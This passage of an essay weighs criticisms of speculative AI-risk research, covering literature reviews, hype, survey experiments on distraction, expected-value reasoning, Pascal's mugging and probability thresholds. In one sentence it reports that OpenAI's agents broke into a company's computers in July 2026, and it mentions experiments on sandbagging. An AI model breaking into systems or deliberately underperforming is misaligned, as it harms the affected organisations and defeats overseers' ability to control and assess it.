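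In an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, Maslen uses a similar distinction to propose that the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the more theoretical the inquiry should stay. By this rule, researchers can already make practical recommendations about supervising AI agents that do research, because they can observe what those agents do and where they fail. A discussion of what a superintelligence would owe people might improve moral theory, but it would be a poor basis for a law.

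### Weak foundations

Other critics have examined the quality of the research itself. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. They found 233 results in Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly publications. They removed duplicates, which left 188, then narrowed these to 110 by reading the abstracts and to 81 by reading the full papers. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

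Many of the papers described AI in human terms. A large share linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar mental states, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. One stated that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. AGI was poorly defined, and Bareis and colleagues came to see it as more a mindset than a theory.

Other papers gave precise probabilities for events that nobody knows how to predict. One suggested that building AGI from language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make their authors seem more objective than they are. They are right that giving a more precise number adds no evidence, although a number does show readers how confident an author is.

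Almost all of the papers assumed that AI's abilities would keep growing, without discussing what its development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose work is one of the few exceptions, examined the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it exceeds people as much as people exceed mice. He argued that this idea would require extraordinary evidence, and that the existing evidence is against it, because hardware is improving more slowly and each new discovery takes more research effort.

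These are serious faults, but the review covers only part of the field. Bareis and colleagues chose indexed journal articles because they expected them to have passed stricter checks. But AI researchers often publish technical work first as preprints or company reports, and the search would have missed most of these. The search phrases, such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", also favour dramatic papers. A careful experiment on sandbagging would not appear unless the paper contained one of them.

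The search took place on 27 September 2024, so it also missed two years of rapid change. Some research outside the sample does what Bareis and colleagues ask for. Epoch AI estimated how far electricity, chips and data would allow training to grow, and Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be to sustain itself. Either study could have found that growth would soon stop.

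The criticism about consciousness also applies only to papers that rely on AI being conscious. An AI agent can break into a company's computers without being conscious. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, assuming they weren't conscious. Bareis and colleagues mostly use words instead of counts to describe how common each fault is, so readers can't tell what share of the 81 papers their criticism applies to.

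Grba goes further and argues that most speculation about AGI can't legitimately guide policy. He says that without a precise definition of intelligence, nobody can measure how close a machine is to AGI. He adds that the arrival of AGI would be a unique event, so forecasters can't check their predictions against earlier cases. He also criticises scholars of existential risk, noting that they are mostly white men from wealthy Western countries and have paid little attention to people who already live in dangerous conditions.

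Grba's point about unique events is a good reason to distrust any exact date for the singularity. It applies less to the automated researcher, because developers can define that system by its tasks and measure each step towards it. The scholars' narrow background could explain why they overlook some dangers, but it doesn't show that the dangers they study are imaginary. Grba writes as a polemicist, and his conclusion that speculative AI has been "futile, counterproductive, or dangerous" doesn't account for work that produced useful tests, such as the cybersecurity thresholds that OpenAI defined in advance.

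### Who benefits from speculation?

A prediction can be useful to a company even if it never comes true. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some vague point in the future. Ordinary hype usually ends in disappointment when a product fails to do what its makers promised, but nobody can show that a promise this vague has failed, so deep hype can keep attracting money for much longer.

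Uncertainty makes such a promise more attractive to investors. A drug such as insulin has a definite use, so people soon find out whether it works. AGI might transform medicine, warfare or office work, so each investor can imagine the benefit that matters most to them. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that venture capital firms routinely fund companies that make no profit yet but might grow enormously. He argues that the resulting story presents private companies as the rightful guides of humanity's future and makes regulation seem obsolete.

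His paper is theoretical and draws on statements by industry leaders. It shows how they describe AGI, but it doesn't measure how much money or political influence those descriptions bring them. The theory also fits some promises better than others. Unlike a promise that AGI will one day "solve" the economy, OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 has a date and a rough definition, so people will be able to see whether the company misses it.

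Warnings can also serve a company's interests. Grba points out that leading AI companies often warn about the dangers of AGI while suggesting that only companies with strong internal controls should receive a licence to build it. Such a rule could protect them from smaller competitors. But speculation can also lead to rules that companies dislike. California's bill SB 1047 would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm from models more advanced than any known to exist. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. To find out whom a warning serves, people therefore have to look at the rule its authors want.

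In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an alternative to both the promises and the warnings. They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, mostly over decades and under human control. Developers have to turn a better model into a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work to benefit from it. Both steps take time, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

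In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend making society more resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks, because this would help whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. They are wary of policies aimed specifically at preventing superintelligence, such as restricting powerful models to a few developers. If superintelligence turned out to be a mistaken idea, those policies would have concentrated power for nothing.

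This is a strong argument for precautions that work in many possible futures. But it is also a forecast about AI that doesn't exist, and could be wrong. OpenAI's researchers have adopted AI agents very quickly, perhaps because they build the tools and can check the results themselves. If AI research speeds up long before hospitals or courts change how they work, slow adoption elsewhere will give governments little protection.

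### Does it distract from present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk makes people less concerned about present harms. They published their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

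The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. All participants then rated outcomes on measures including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings.

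| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, from 1 to 5 | Up 0.28 | Not comparable | Up 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, from 1 to 5 | Up 0.18 | Not comparable | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | Not comparable | Up 0.36, not significant after correction | Up 0.07, not significant |
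| Impact of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | Not comparable | Down 0.42, just short of significance after correction | Up 0.11, not significant |

The corrections matter because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and about three would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level even if none of the effects were real. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in the second study, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. Judging by its figures, the plausible range in the third study was from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distracting effect is unlikely. People in all the groups still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

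Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) provide similar evidence in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for campaign and policy organisations, and they tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about harms closer to their own lives, such as losing a job or damage to their mental health. If warnings about extinction have little effect on the public, they are unlikely to displace its other worries.

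These experiments can't show how speculation about AI affects funding or laws. *Nature*'s concerns included policymakers and companies as well as public opinion. A person can worry about two things at once, but funders have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. The participants also read a few headlines once, whereas officials may hear the same warnings for years from advisers they trust. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the results leave open how speculation affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

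Researchers could test whether studying speculative AI diverts resources from existing problems by tracking grants and staff over several years. Suppose an agency has ten people working on biased hiring software and decides to study automated AI research. Transferring two of the ten would take staff away from the existing work, though it might still be worthwhile, whereas hiring two more people would not. The money could also come from a donor who would never have funded research on hiring software, which a survey of public opinion could not show.

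*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that researchers disagree even about whether resources are unevenly divided. It also finds that people concerned about present harms and people concerned about future ones support many of the same policies, including stronger regulation and better accountability. For example, a requirement to report serious AI incidents would help with both kinds of harm. Policies like this reduce competition for resources, but research projects with no shared purpose would still compete.

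### Tiny chances of enormous harm

People who study improbable disasters usually defend their work by calculating an expected value, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. This calculation is useful when there is some evidence for both numbers. The table below uses hypothetical numbers to show what happens to the calculation as the harm grows and the probability shrinks.

| Event | Probability | Lives lost | Expected lives lost |
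|---|---|---|---|
| A serious industrial accident | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A disaster that kills everyone alive | 1 in 10 million | 8 billion | 800 |
| A disaster that prevents a vast future population from existing | 1 in 1 trillion | 10 quadrillion | 10,000 |

By this calculation, the third event deserves a hundred times as much concern as the first. But nobody can distinguish one chance in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, and the smaller probability would reduce the expected loss from 10,000 lives to 10. The number of future people is also a guess, and anyone who wants the event to seem more important can imagine more of them. Grba criticises strong longtermism, the view that people should mainly do what is best for the very distant future, because it relies on such calculations.

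Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for $10 and promises to use magical powers to save an enormous number of lives in return. However unlikely this is, the stranger can always promise enough lives that paying has a higher expected value than keeping the money. Someone who always chose the option with the higher expected value would have to pay every such stranger.

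A precaution can also have a tiny chance of causing the disaster it is meant to prevent. If it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the future and a two-in-a-trillion chance of destroying it, the calculation recommends against it, but nobody could know which chance was larger. Grba's example is a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considers monitoring everyone constantly through wearable cameras and microphones to protect against technologies that could destroy civilisation. A government could use such a system to end political freedom, and this danger is much easier to establish than some of the dangers the system would guard against.

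The calculation can even fail to give a finite answer. For example, in an endless series of possible disasters, the first might have a probability of 1/2 and kill 2 people, the second a probability of 1/4 and kill 4, and so on. Each adds one expected death, so the total is infinite, although very large disasters are extremely improbable.

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that unlikely disasters deserve attention, though he does not accept every claim about them. He proposes that the more damage a possible failure would do, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but NASA engineers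 questioned afterwards estimated it at about 1 in 100.

Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. The comparison is hard to apply because airlines count accidents per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. A company that runs thousands of experiments a year would face a much stricter limit if the one-in-10-million risk applied to the whole year rather than to each experiment.

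Price accepts that his principle could otherwise prohibit almost anything, but says that Pascal's mugging doesn't apply to AI because experts' estimates of the chance of disaster are far from tiny. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Answers to such surveys depend heavily on wording, so this number may be badly wrong. But even if it were fifty times too high, the risk would still be one in a thousand, and nobody would accept that chance of an aeroplane crashing. A risk that large justifies research on the danger, but not every proposed precaution.

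### Minimum probabilities

Some philosophers avoid Pascal's mugging by ignoring any probability below a fixed threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed about 1 in 10,000, because he calculated that a healthy 56-year-old man has that chance of dying within the next day and observed that such a man doesn't worry about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton has more recently suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, so the choice between them matters a great deal.

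In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*, the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people should give moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, with one in a thousand as the threshold. Moral consideration means taking a being's interests into account, and does not have to mean giving it the same rights as a person. Sebo and Long also argue that some AI systems will reach this threshold by 2030, even on pessimistic assumptions about what consciousness requires.

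They multiply the probabilities that AI will meet several conditions. In a simplified example, suppose consciousness requires four things and an AI system has a 20% chance of having each, given that it has the others. The chance that it has all four is 0.16%, above the threshold. If each chance were 15%, the combined chance would be 0.05%, below the threshold. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to tell 15% from 20%, so the calculation can't settle whether the system deserves consideration.

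The cut-off also sharply divides nearly identical cases. A system with a 0.11% chance of being conscious would count, but one with a 0.09% chance would not. Sebo and Long could reply that a being's interests should carry less weight when it is less likely to be conscious, so it would matter less which side of the cut-off a being falls on. But someone would still have to decide how much to spend on an enormous number of doubtful cases, possibly including insects and very simple software.

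Ignoring risks below a threshold has two further problems. Analysts could divide a 1% danger into 20 scenarios with a 0.05% chance each, and a rule that ignored anything below 0.1% would then dismiss them all. Small risks also accumulate. If a company runs an experiment every day with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 31%. Analysts can avoid both problems by applying the threshold to the total risk over a period, but they have to agree on which scenarios belong together and how long the period should be.
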